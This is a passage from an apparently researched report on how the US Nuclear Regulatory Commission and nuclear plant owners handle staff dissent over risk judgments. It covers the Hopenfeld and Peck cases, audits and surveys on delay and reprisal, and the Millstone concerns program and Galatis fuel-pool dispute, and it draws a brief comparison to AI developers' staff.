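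| Other severe accidents could rupture the tubes | Unresolved | Staff continued to study it separately |

He was right about the flaw in the staff's method for predicting crack growth, but this did not overturn the result. The staff assumed that a crack's signal would grow at a steady rate until the next inspection. But several small cracks can grow slowly side by side and then join into a larger crack that grows much faster. The subcommittee agreed that a straight line did not describe this growth. It still thought that a steep enough line would cover nearly all cases, though an occasional crack would exceed it.

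The subcommittee made a similar judgment about missed cracks. The staff assumed that inspectors found 60% of cracks, whatever their size, and scaled up the number found accordingly. This understated the number of very small cracks and overstated the number of large ones. If inspectors found no cracks of a given size, the estimate for that size was zero. The subcommittee thought the staff were relying on these errors to cancel out, but the overall result was still cautious in the examples it saw.

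The subcommittee's most important finding, in 2001, was that the staff did not have a technically defensible understanding of the sudden loss of pressure on which Hopenfeld's whole estimate depended. The agency had approved the voltage rule years earlier, so plants had been relying on an estimate whose central assumption nobody had properly tested. The staff later studied the forces and concluded that they would have little effect on cracks, and the committee accepted this. Hopenfeld's figure therefore now looks much too high, although he was right in the 1990s that the agency had not done the work needed to dismiss it.

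### What the plant licences required

Hopenfeld mainly disputed what licences should allow. The 40% limit was a licence condition, and the NRC amended it for each plant that adopted the voltage rule, so an owner who kept a cracked tube in service under an amended licence was following the rules.

He did claim that the new method would let plants exceed the federal limits on radiation doses, and that the Braidwood plant in Illinois already did. Reactor water contains a little radioactive iodine, and leaking fuel rods can release it faster when pressure suddenly drops. His claim depended on how much faster, and the agency's calculations assumed 500 times the normal rate. An owner who expected more water to leak could still meet the dose limit on paper by accepting a lower limit on iodine in the water.

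Braidwood lowered its iodine limit from 1 microcurie per gram to 0.35, which reduced the predicted dose from 80 rem to 28, just under the 30 rem limit. Hopenfeld objected that the release rate rises by a larger factor when the water is cleaner. He would have started from 80 rem and multiplied it by at least ten to allow for the sudden drop in pressure.

The NRC subcommittee tested this with published data, mostly from ordinary reactor shutdowns. Its high-end estimate of the factor was 28 at 1 microcurie per gram, 169 at 0.1, and 1,630 at 0.01, so Hopenfeld was right that the factor rises as the concentration falls. By these figures, a factor of 500 was cautious at Braidwood's limit and too low only below about 0.03. However, the staff themselves thought that a steam pipe break could make the factor four to nine times larger. The subcommittee concluded that the staff's position was not technically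 defensible, but it did not rule on whether Braidwood had broken the dose limit.

The staff kept the factor of 500. The committee urged them in 2004 to work out the physical cause of the iodine release, but they declined. An agency review panel later judged that the question had low safety significance, and the committee did not object to dropping it.

### The Indian Point 2 failure

On 15 February 2000, while Hopenfeld's dissent was waiting for a panel, a tube ruptured at Indian Point 2 in New York and leaked about 150 gallons a minute. It was the most recent of about eleven such ruptures worldwide since 1975. The subcommittee cited these ruptures as evidence that tubes do fail in practice.

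The accident supported part of Hopenfeld's case. The NRC lists it as a case in which an inspection had missed a serious flaw, along with flaws found at two other plants in 2002. But the accident was not a failure of the voltage rule, which applied to cracks on the outside of tubes, at the support plates. The Indian Point crack started on the inside of a tube, at a sharp bend. No steam pipe broke either, so the accident could not show whether many tubes would fail together.

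Travers turned to the advisory committee five months later. In his memo he gave the failure to form a staff panel as his reason and did not mention Indian Point, so the memo does not show that the two events were connected. The subcommittee did remark, without naming a plant, that recent events suggested some owners were not carrying out the monitoring as well as the staff expected.

### Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

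Diablo Canyon has two reactors on the California coast, about midway between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Geologists identified a major fault, the Hosgri, while Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was building the plant. The company reanalysed the design and made extensive changes. According to an NRC legal filing, a licensing board ruled after a contested hearing that the plant could withstand an earthquake on the Hosgri, and an appeal board agreed. The NRC granted the first operating licence in 1984.

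The Shoreline fault was discovered in 2008 and reportedly runs within 300 metres of the plant's cooling water intake. In 2011 PG&E sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. Peck described its results in the filing that became the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* on Diablo Canyon. By PG&E's own calculations, three nearby faults could shake the plant much harder than the earthquake used to set its safe shutdown design basis, the level of shaking that the equipment needed to shut the reactors down safely must survive.

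The agency compared the new faults with the Hosgri instead. Its staff treated shaking from the Shoreline fault, including its effect on the San Luis Bay and Los Osos faults, as less severe than the Hosgri earthquake, for which the plant had already passed review. They reasoned that a plant able to survive the larger shock could survive the smaller ones. This was a serious argument because the agency had tested the Hosgri analysis in a contested hearing and PG&E had strengthened the plant in response to it.

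Comparing two seismic analyses works only if they use compatible methods. Engineers make assumptions at every stage when they calculate how shaking moves through a building and how much stress reaches each pipe and pump. A plant might be judged safe in a strong earthquake under one set of assumptions but unsafe in a weaker one under a stricter set. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* reports that Peck had found that PG&E had not fully checked whether the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that some of its other evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept.

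### What Peck said the licence required

Most of Peck's case concerned the licence. He thought that the new shaking figures put the plant outside its design basis, and that PG&E needed a licence amendment before it could rely on the Hosgri comparison. He wanted the reactors shut until this was settled. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the plant, said that PG&E had applied for an amendment at the NRC's urging, and that the agency had rejected the application as deficient. If so, the agency's position was a little awkward, because it let the plant run without the amendment it had urged PG&E to seek.

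The two sides also disagreed about what the licence consisted of. One document in the NRC's records defines the plant's licensing basis as the applicable regulations, PG&E's written commitments and the design basis. If that definition is read narrowly, the hearings and safety reviews on the Hosgri fault might show that the plant was safe without changing the earthquake standard it had to meet. A broader reading makes the Hosgri analysis an already accepted standard for the plant, which the staff could use for new faults.

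Peck's concern was that running the plant outside its design basis wears away the safety margin. He did not claim to have shown that it would fail in an earthquake. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, which printed his summary of the case, records that he noted no immediate or significant safety issue. The Associated Press reporter Blood (2014), in *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown*, instead emphasised his recommendation to shut the reactors until the agency could determine whether they would withstand strong shaking. These positions are compatible, since an inspector can think a plant is probably safe and still object to its running before anyone has done the required analysis.

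### The panel, the appeal and the release of the papers

Peck had been the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon for five years. He first filed a non-concurrence in 2012, according to his *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014). When that did not settle the matter, he filed his DPO on 19 July 2013.

The panel ruled against him, as the local newspaper New Times reported, and he appealed. Mark Satorius, then the executive director for operations, rejected the appeal in September 2014, finding no immediate or significant safety concern at the plant. On the licence, the agency said there is "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for new earthquake data. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014) quotes that passage along with Peck's response. He said he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements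 but was still not fully convinced the agency had got it right.

The case took about 14 months from the DPO to the appeal decision, far less than Hopenfeld's. The press had reported parts of the earlier dispute in 2013. Peck had asked for the DPO itself to be released, but it stayed confidential until the Associated Press reported on it in August 2014. The NRC published the case file on 10 September. According to New Times' *Solid Ground*, the announcement came within an hour of PG&E's own report that the plant was safe. The next morning, the NRC official who ran the dissent program emailed Peck to tell him that the file was public.

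It is unclear whether the agency would have published the file so soon without the leak. The case had just closed, which is when the agency usually releases files, but an internal email about the file that week was marked urgent. In Hopenfeld's case, the agency had released papers for public comment before the review, so outside engineers could study the argument while it might still affect the result.

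The environmental group Friends of the Earth continued the dispute by petitioning the NRC to take enforcement action. It argued that the Hosgri comparison was not enough to show that the plant had an adequate safety margin. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) describes how the staff handled the petition. The NRC was still issuing notices about the petition more than two years after Peck lost his appeal.

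### How far a panel can change an estimate

Hopenfeld took his higher figure from the NRC's research office, and Peck took his from the plant's owner. The agency already had both figures and had reasons for not relying on them, so the reviewers had to judge those reasons and did not produce a new estimate. The advisory subcommittee said it could not work out how much the voltage rule added to the risk that other severe accidents would rupture the tubes.

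Reviewers can make the staff justify an assumption. Hopenfeld's reviewers said the risk studies should include multiple tube failures until the staff could show that such failures were improbable. The research that followed supported the staff, but it might not have, and the agency needed to know either way. Reviewers can do less when the dispute is about which method the rules permit. If several methods are acceptable, a dissenter like Peck has to show that the agency's choice was unacceptable, not just that another method is better.

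Hopenfeld also benefited from having a standing committee as his panel. An ordinary panel finishes its work when it submits its report, but the advisory committee reviewed the staff's action plan (NRC, 2001) in October 2001 and was still questioning the staff's accident models in the NRC's *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS in NUREG-1740* (2004). However, the committee could only advise. It agreed that the 2-volt limit was cautious enough to close the matter, but it never accepted the staff's use of voltage to predict leaks in the wider tubes. One plant was still using that method in February 2009.

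## What audits, surveys and filing counts show about the NRC's program

The Hopenfeld and Peck cases are too unusual to show how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally handles a differing professional opinion (DPO). The agency's inspector general audited the DPO program in 2000, a panel of managers reviewed its case files in 2002, and the agency has surveyed its staff about it since 1994. Together these studies show fairly clearly how slow the process was and how many people distrusted it, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it improved the agency's decisions.

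### Delays and missing records

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 59 people, 27 of whom had filed, and five years of files from seven offices. At the time of the audit, employees still had to file a differing professional view before they could file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

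The NRC's rules suggested 49 days for handling a differing view. Only one of the seven offices kept to that schedule, and the offices' average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. At headquarters, 11% of panel reports arrived within the 30 days allowed.

Excluding two long cases, the auditors found that DPOs took about 200 days on average. One of the excluded cases, almost certainly Hopenfeld's from the description, had been open for six years, and including it raised the average to nearly 700 days. Adding the other, which had taken five years, raised it to more than 900. Such large changes mean the average covered very few cases, and the figures fit if there were just three others. Knowing that two of roughly five DPOs had taken five years or more would have been more useful to a prospective filer than any of the averages.

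The auditors could not be sure how many DPOs there had been, because the agency had no accurate list. One headquarters office could not account for any views filed before 1998.

Filers had mixed views of the reviews. Only 9 of the 27 thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 who gave an opinion called the process ineffective. But 18 said they would use it again, some because they were convinced their issue mattered, and three said they never would.

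Some complaints concerned who sat on the panels. One former employee said that a panel member was asked to check his own calculations. In another case, the first panel's members reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and they rejected the filing. A second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. This is the closest the audit comes to a test of whether independence matters, though the second panel may have had better evidence.

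Managers did not always carry out a panel's recommendations. One panel rejected a filer's technical point but found flaws in the NRC program concerned and recommended improvements. The office director agreed with the recommendations, but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them.

### How often a filing changed a decision

William Travers, then the executive director for operations, accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but objected to their talk of "resolving" disputes. He told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus". In his view, the agency should judge it by whether it aired views accurately, completely and on time, not by whether filers liked the outcome.

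This is reasonable up to a point, since many dissenters are presumably wrong and a good process will disappoint them. But a program could meet Travers's standard without ever correcting a mistaken risk estimate. Managers were still willing to accept that years later. In his review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018), an NRC process specialist, found wide agreement among his interviewees that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal reply.

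The best evidence on outcomes comes from the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a report by a panel of five managers and a union official. The panel read all 47 case files since the previous review in 1994, covering 39 differing professional views and 8 differing professional opinions, though members recused themselves from cases they had been involved in. It also interviewed 19 filers and members of review panels.

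One of their tasks was to find filers who deserved recognition. They picked out 16 cases, dropped three as not significant enough, and found that the agency had already recognised six of the filers. They recommended awards for two of the remaining seven because their filings had led to changed and improved regulatory decisions, and letters of commendation for the other five.

At least 2 of the 47 files (about 4%) therefore changed a regulatory decision, and 13 (28%) contained a contribution that someone thought worth recognising. The share that changed a decision probably lies between those figures, but this range is only a rough guide because the panel was choosing people to reward, not measuring outcomes. Some of the six it set aside may also have changed decisions, and the same dispute could appear in two files, once as a view and once as a DPO.

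The NRC panel recommended that the agency drop the first step, appoint a program manager and finish every case within 120 days, with rare exceptions. It also advised the agency to stop routinely releasing DPO files unless the filer asked, because publicity might deter people from filing. That concern was sensible, but withholding the files made successful dissents harder for outsiders to count.

The NRC had apparently not been tracking which filings made a positive difference or how many hours each took, and in 2018 Harrison recommended that it do so. Its tracking systems had data to confirm the complaints he collected about delay, but none on the other complaints.

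### What happened to people who filed

Eighteen of the people the auditors interviewed in 2000 described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or a chilling effect. Eleven of these were complaints about the review, for example that it was late, incomplete or never took place. Thirteen involved more direct harm to the filer, such as a worse appraisal, a transfer out of their speciality or an investigation. Sixteen of the 27 filers believed that filing led to some form of retaliation. One long-serving employee told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he was not afraid himself but had recently advised a newer colleague not to file because it would damage that colleague's career.

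In 2010, the inspector general looked at non-concurrences after some employees claimed that filing one had lowered their appraisals. In several cases, the filer's score had dropped in the next rating period. The auditors could not establish that the filing was the reason. To do so, they would have needed to know how the same managers rated similar employees who had not objected.

The agency's Office of Enforcement, which runs the program, also examined reprisal in an internal study, made public through the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The office sent anonymous surveys to people whose non-concurrences and DPOs had closed, first for cases up to the end of 2013 and then for cases from 2014 to 2016. According to the study, many of them believed they had suffered some negative consequence. The agency blacked out the figures because it said the groups were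 small enough for readers to identify individuals.

David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, had requested the study and obtained an uncensored copy of the page on DPO filers from a confidential source. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) inferred from the percentages that nine people had answered the first survey. Everyone who answered the second reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent, because every figure was either 0% or 100%. He added that more than one filer had told him privately that they had reported harm in the survey.

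Formal complaints were much rarer. The Office of Enforcement asked the inspector general, the personnel and legal offices and the staff union for their records. It found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years, though it could not rule out having counted one complaint twice. The office suggested that employees might not complain because they expected nobody to believe them, feared further retaliation, or saw that the grievance process could involve the managers they were accusing.

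### What the rest of the staff expected

Most NRC employees never file anything, so their view of the program depends on what they hear from others. In 1994, 25% of those who answered a staff survey thought the climate for using the DPO process was favourable, 40% thought it was not, and 33% had no opinion. Some described filing as "suicidal to your career". Later surveys, which the NRC study brings together, were more encouraging:

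| Statement | Agreed in an earlier survey | Agreed in the latest survey covered |
|---|---|---|
| It is usually safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| My managers actively try to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% (2015) |
| I can raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences | 65% (2016) | 69% (2017) |

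The large gains in the first two rows came early, and neither figure changed significantly between 2009 and 2015. Over the same years, the share of staff who answered the survey fell from 87% to 70%. If employees who distrusted management were the most likely to stop answering, the later results are somewhat too favourable. The study raises the possibility that staff were dissatisfied with how managers had responded to earlier surveys.

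In 2015 about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use the non-concurrence process or the DPO program in appropriate circumstances, and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. Lochbaum (2015) reported in *Chillin' at the NRC* that in the 2012 survey, which 2,981 people answered, only a slight majority thought the DPO program was effective.

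The text of the reprisal study may well have reversed the answers to a 2015 survey question about whether using these procedures harms a career. According to the text, about a third of employees believed that it does. But employees were responding to a statement that there was *no* negative effect. About half did not know, and in 2012 only 18% had disagreed with the statement. If the answers were reversed, about a third of staff in 2015 thought filing was harmless and fewer than a fifth thought it was harmful.

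Lochbaum compared the NRC's 2012 results with a survey at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where workers had discovered severe damage to the reactor vessel head in 2002. Even after the repairs were complete, the NRC kept the plant shut until the spring of 2004 because it thought the owner had not done enough to restore a proper safety culture. In the plant survey, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the dissent procedures. Among the plant's workers, 21% disagreed with the statement that management did not tolerate retaliation, while 18% of NRC staff thought that filing would hurt a career. Lochbaum argued that the NRC had made the owner fix the plant's safety culture but did little about its own beyond repeating the survey.

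The two surveys asked different questions, so the close match in their numbers means less than it seems to. An employee can feel free to talk to a manager and still not want to fill in a DPO form. Lochbaum also wrote that 39% of NRC workers, including the undecided, did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command. On a similar question in 2017, 17% gave an unfavourable answer and 14% were neutral.

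The agency's own practice gives his comparison some support. The NRC study estimates that about 20% of employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. It also says that when 20% or more of the workers at a nuclear plant report a fear of retaliation, the agency has historically thought the plant's management might need to act. The NRC would probably have questioned a plant owner with these results.

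The Office of Enforcement found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment", although there was room for improvement. Lochbaum thought the same data proved that the agency had a chilled work environment. The study defines this as several people, or one group or level of staff, perceiving that managers discourage or punish raising concerns. Lochbaum is right by that definition, but an agency with thousands of employees can easily meet it, and meeting it does not show how many safety concerns went unheard.

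### What a low number of filings can mean

Few employees use either procedure. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a set of slides for staff, charts annual filings. The chart for non-concurrences covers 2007 to 2019, and its scale stops at 25. The scale for DPOs stops at 10. Lochbaum likewise put DPOs at fewer than a dozen a year. The response rate in 2012 implies a workforce of nearly 3,800, so even ten DPOs a year would be fewer than three per thousand employees.

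The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, and staff settle many disagreements in conversation, so a low number of filings could be good news. Suppose that in one year 100 employees think an official risk estimate is seriously wrong and ten of them file. Colleagues might resolve 80 of the other 90 disputes informally, leaving ten employees who say nothing, or they might resolve only ten, leaving 80 who say nothing. The agency would record ten filings in both cases. A rise in filings is also hard to interpret, because staff may have become more confident or managers may have stopped listening to informal objections. Harrison found broad agreement at the agency that the number could rise or fall for good or bad reasons and was therefore not a measure of success.

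In the 2015 survey, about 12% of all employees (82% of the 15%) both ruled out filing and said they feared the consequences. If they disagree with official positions as often as their colleagues do, fear would prevent about one potential filing in eight. This estimate may be too low, because saying in a survey that one would file carries no risk, and nearly a quarter of staff were unsure. It may also be too high, because some of those who ruled out a formal filing might still raise the matter with a supervisor.

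The questions printed in the reprisal study were about what employees would do in appropriate circumstances, not whether they had ever thought a safety judgment was wrong and said nothing. So nobody knows how many employees have kept quiet in this way. An anonymous survey could include that question, but the answers would not show how many of the silent employees were right, because no panel would have examined their arguments.

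### Proposals for less fear and faster reviews

The reprisal study offered managers nine ideas, including a survey question on whether staff had personally experienced reprisal, a panel to check personnel decisions for signs of retaliation before they took effect, and an annual award. Several members of the group that drew up the list thought a new policy against reprisal and a review panel were unnecessary. In June 2018 the executive director, Victor McCree, assigned follow-up work to the staff. Congress then required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out his instructions.

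Harrison's review, completed that November, examined the procedures themselves. He gathered more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions from earlier assessments and from interviews with executives, filers, reviewers and outsiders, including power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Filers worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on the filings worried mostly about how much staff time the procedures took. Harrison called reconciling these concerns the project's biggest challenge, because the agency wanted better reviews that took fewer hours.

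Several of his 20 recommendations reappeared in the 2023 rules, including the "Tiger Team" and the filers' ratings of their own issues. He expected the most from a person with an ombudsman's skills, who would help the two sides talk early and ask everyone afterwards how the case had gone. He also wanted managers to be able to decide a DPO without a panel if it repeated an old issue with no new information and they were confident in the earlier review.

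Managers' concerns dominated again at the June 2025 workshop of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster licensing of new reactors. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) lists the positions that participants and separate interviewees had held, including five commissioners and four executive directors. By a rough count, 20 of the 26 positions were on the Commission or in management. The participants and interviewees were experienced, but heavily weighted towards people who had answered dissents rather than filed them.

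Nobody quoted in the report wanted to abolish the program. A former branch chief said many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. Others complained that cases sometimes lasted for years and took staff away from more important safety work. Some blamed managers more than the procedure, saying DPOs dragged on because managers lacked the technical knowledge to settle them. Long exchanges over the wording of a draft could also end in a poor compromise. These accounts were recollections, and the report gives no figures for how many decisions the procedures delayed or for how long.

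Participants noted that some filers only wanted the agency to acknowledge and record their view, and did not expect to overturn anything. Lutz and Cole recommend identifying these filers at the start and giving them a quicker way to finish the process. They also want filers to confirm that the agency has summarised their concern correctly, although the 2023 rules already had the panel send filers a summary for their agreement.

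Their other main proposal is to match the effort spent on a dissent to its safety significance. They point to a procedure that lets NRC inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's licence once they judge that it matters very little for safety. The inspectors must write down why they stopped and can reopen the question if new information appears. For a DPO, a written reason would at least give the dissenter something specific to challenge. But as one former commissioner said at the workshop, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder", and the proposal has the same weakness as the 2026 screening tool when the official estimate is in dispute.

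## Employee concerns programs at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant worker who disputes a risk judgment is usually disputing their employer's judgment, and the employer loses money whenever the reactor is shut down. NRC staff don't have this problem because they assess reactors that belong to other organisations. Plant workers are therefore more comparable to an AI developer's staff than NRC staff are.

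The main formal channel for nuclear plant staff is the employee concerns program, an office outside the line of management that takes workers' safety concerns. Dan Stoddard, chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that every nuclear plant has one, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) mentions them only at some plants. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) discusses these programs but did not require the companies that received it to take any specific action.

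Workers normally report a faulty pump or a wrong procedure through the corrective action program, the plant's everyday system for logging and fixing problems. The concerns program is an alternative for those who have tried that without success or are afraid to try it. Workers can also go straight to the NRC.

### How a program handles a concern

One of the best-documented programs is at Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. The plant's owner rebuilt the program in 1997 on the NRC's orders. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper for the agency's commissioners, describes three stages.

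At intake, a trained interviewer writes down the concern, and the worker confirms the record is accurate. The interviewer then tries to settle the matter informally, sometimes through mediation with the supervisor. If that fails, the program's staff classify the concern and recommend a plan to their director, a stage they call triage. An investigator then determines whether the facts support the concern and keeps the worker informed. The program counts a case as resolved once it has an approved plan to fix the problem, but closes it only when the work is complete.

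The program keeps the worker's identity confidential even if the worker doesn't ask. It takes concerns from current and former employees and contractors. These cover subjects such as reactor safety, security and sexual harassment, so some of its investigators specialise in engineering and others in personnel matters.

In late 1997 the owner moved the program out of its quality assurance department. The program's director then reported to the vice president of human services, who reported to the vice president of operations. NRC inspectors found the program independent enough for unbiased investigations, even though the vice president of operations was responsible for running the reactors. A separate panel of employees watched over the program and reported to the president of the company's nuclear business.

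Suppose the assessor who put the chance of an accident at 5% worked at such a plant. An investigator could check the records to see whether the test was run at the wrong temperature. If everyone agrees about the temperature but not about how much it matters, it is much less clear what substantiating the concern would mean. Callan's account of the three stages mentions neither an independent technical panel nor an appeal, both of which the NRC offers its own employees.

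### What the law protects

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011), prohibits nuclear plant owners and their contractors and subcontractors from discriminating against employees for certain protected activities. Discrimination includes dismissal and other actions that affect pay or working conditions. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 defines the protected activities, which generally relate to administering or enforcing a legal requirement. They include telling the NRC or the employer about a possible violation, and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful.

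The protection clearly covers a worker who reports that the plant skipped a required test, but it is less certain to cover one who thinks the plant ran the test properly and drew the wrong conclusion, because the listed examples all involve breaking a rule. The NRC has read the protection fairly broadly, though. Its summary of a 1986 letter to Duke Power, *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, counts reports of "nuclear safety problems" to an employer as protected, even if the employee never contacts the agency. Nuclear licences are also so detailed that an engineer can often connect a doubtful safety analysis to some requirement.

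An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor under section 211. The NRC can separately fine the company, and a 2007 rule clarified that it can fine contractors too. Employers also cannot use contracts to keep workers quiet. Under the rule for companies that transport radioactive material, no employment or settlement agreement may discourage an employee from giving the NRC information about matters it regulates.

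Workers can ask the NRC for an inspection, and *10 CFR Part 19* provides for an informal review if the agency decides that an inspection is not warranted. However, a concern taken to the NRC may end up back with the company. The NRC explained in a 1996 letter that it sometimes refers allegations to the plant's owner to save resources, after rewriting them to hide the source and making reasonable efforts to warn the worker. It then reviews the owner's answer and checks the findings as it thinks appropriate.

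These rules deal with individual cases, usually after someone has been harmed. The NRC also expects each plant to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or with the agency. Managers are expected to review those concerns promptly and report back to the employees who raised them.

### George Galatis and the fuel pool

In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which then owned the Millstone nuclear plant, was ordering a part for the cooling system for the used-fuel pool at the plant's oldest reactor. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, he found no calculation in the safety report for how the plant was actually using the pool.

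Used fuel keeps producing heat for years and is hottest just after it leaves the reactor. Plants of Millstone's age normally moved a third of the fuel into the pool at each refuelling. Since the early 1970s, Millstone had routinely moved all of it, which TIME describes as an emergency procedure, and had not always waited the required 250 hours for it to cool. The pool was receiving nearly three times as much heat as its analysis covered. The report was also supposed to show that the fuel would stay cool if the main cooling system failed, but the company had analysed the failure of a less important system instead.

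In a memo that June, Galatis claimed that the plant was violating its licence and that the pool might be unsafe, partly because some cooling pipes could not withstand an earthquake as required. The company did nothing for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice.

In early 1993 he persuaded the company to hire a consultant, Holtec, which agreed that nobody had properly analysed the pool and later warned that the water could boil if the main cooling system failed. Eric DeBarba, the vice president in charge of nuclear engineering, thought these calculations were too conservative, since the pool had never boiled and staff would have plenty of time to respond to a problem. He told TIME that the company had "legitimate professional differences of opinion" on the subject, and pointed to a 1977 statement in which the NRC appeared to allow a full unloading when operations made it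 desirable.

Engineers could reasonably debate DeBarba's argument about response time. But by treating the whole matter as a difference of opinion, the company could keep debating it while the plant went on unloading all its fuel. Northeast set up a task force and then hired a second consultant, which also agreed with Galatis. A third consultant, the retired NRC official Jim Partlow, at first questioned Galatis's motives but changed his mind after reading the technical reports. In March 1994 Partlow criticised the company's slow response and suggested that it reward Galatis. Northeast formed another task force and did not modify the cooling system.

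Galatis went to the NRC in April 1994. After waiting months, he filed again with a list of 16 problems, and an investigator contacted him four months later. The investigator then discussed the allegations with Northeast, and the NRC called this an inadvertent breach of confidentiality. Galatis told TIME that the company had lowered his performance rating, sent his personnel file to its lawyers and offered to move him out of the nuclear group. DeBarba said he was unaware of any harassment.

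In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to act against Northeast, which had already applied to change its licence. DeBarba set up a team to get the pool ready and kept Galatis off it. According to TIME, Galatis had already raised most of the six serious problems the team found. On 9 November 1995 the NRC approved the licence change, which made full unloading a normal procedure under specified controls.

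He was largely right about the licence. That December, the NRC's acting inspector general said the company might have violated it, and a later NRC review found that nine sites with fifteen reactors had to change their licensing documents or refuelling practices. It is harder to say whether he was right about the danger. The same review judged the safety margins adequate, but by then Millstone had repaired its system and accepted new controls. The licence breach forced the agency to act. Without it, the dispute over boiling might have remained one of DeBarba's differences of opinion.

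### A disputed valve

Another Millstone case is closer to a pure dispute over risk. In the early 1990s, an engineering supervisor, whose name the NRC redacted from its released case review, concluded that a check valve would leak after 22 years without maintenance. If it leaked, the reactor's containment might not hold in radioactive material during an accident.

The supervisor offered management two alternative conclusions. The plant could shut down until someone had assessed the valve, or, under the exact wording of the licence, it could run until its next refuelling. He later admitted that he was shifting responsibility to others. Colleagues asked him to list the option to keep running first, and he agreed. The licensing department, which had information from a law firm, then wrote its own report concluding that the containment was working properly.

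After about three years, an outside firm tested the valve and found it unacceptably unreliable. The engineering director still disagreed but let the reactor's supervisors and staff, who by then had the test result, vote on the matter. They sided with the original assessment by 17 to 1.

By that time the supervisor had lost his position in a November 1993 reorganisation. The NRC's reviewers concluded that he and a second supervisor had been demoted partly because of their safety work, in violation of 10 CFR 50.7. His case shows that a licence can hinder a dissenter as well as help one, because the company relied on the licence's wording to answer a question about a valve's condition.

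### Why the internal program failed

Throughout these years Northeast had an internal channel called the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, with three or four full-time staff. In January 1996 the company's own study concluded that the program had been and remained ineffective. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) summarises the reasons. Managers failed to fix the problems they identified, found it hard to admit mistakes, and tended to punish people who raised concerns. Senior executives had never properly supported the program.

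Northeast's own studies had produced similar findings since 1991. One 1996 document, obtained by TIME, found that 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. About two dozen employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising concerns, and the NRC had fined it in two cases. Galatis complained that the bonus system rewarded people who avoided costly safety issues, although Northeast said it had other bonuses for those who raised them.

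The NRC also reviewed ten years of cases and found that Millstone workers had brought it an average of 42 allegations a year. It took this as a sign that the plant's internal program was not working. But the agency had investigated and confirmed many of those allegations and issued penalties over the years, and the plant had not improved.

All three Millstone reactors shut down between November 1995 and March 1996, the first for refuelling and the others because of faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that needed the commissioners' permission to restart. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the agency later imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, and that repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner. The shutdown cost the company much more than the fine and probably did far more to make it cooperate.

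### The order and the overseer

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay an independent organisation to oversee it. The overseer had to report to the company and the agency at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers could not soften its findings before the agency saw them. It could review technical work, investigate harassment and survey employees. Its staff had free access to the site and could not include anyone who had worked on the activities being checked.

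The overseer referred safety concerns elsewhere rather than acting as another complaints office. If workers brought it a concern, it had to encourage them to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If they refused both, the overseer would pass the concern to the NRC.

Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the choice in 1997. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the company for a year after the oversight ended, so that it would have no reason to write flattering reports to win more business. The company later asked to drop this restriction so that it could keep using Little Harbor, and NRC staff did not object. Dropping it may have been sensible for Millstone, but such a ban works only if the overseer expects it to stay in force.

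Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. It asked whether they were willing to raise concerns, whether they expected the company to handle them properly, and what they thought of the working atmosphere. It combined the answers with case files and its own observations to grade the plant on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The grades ran from red, for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, for world class. Red or the lowest yellow meant the plant was not ready to restart.

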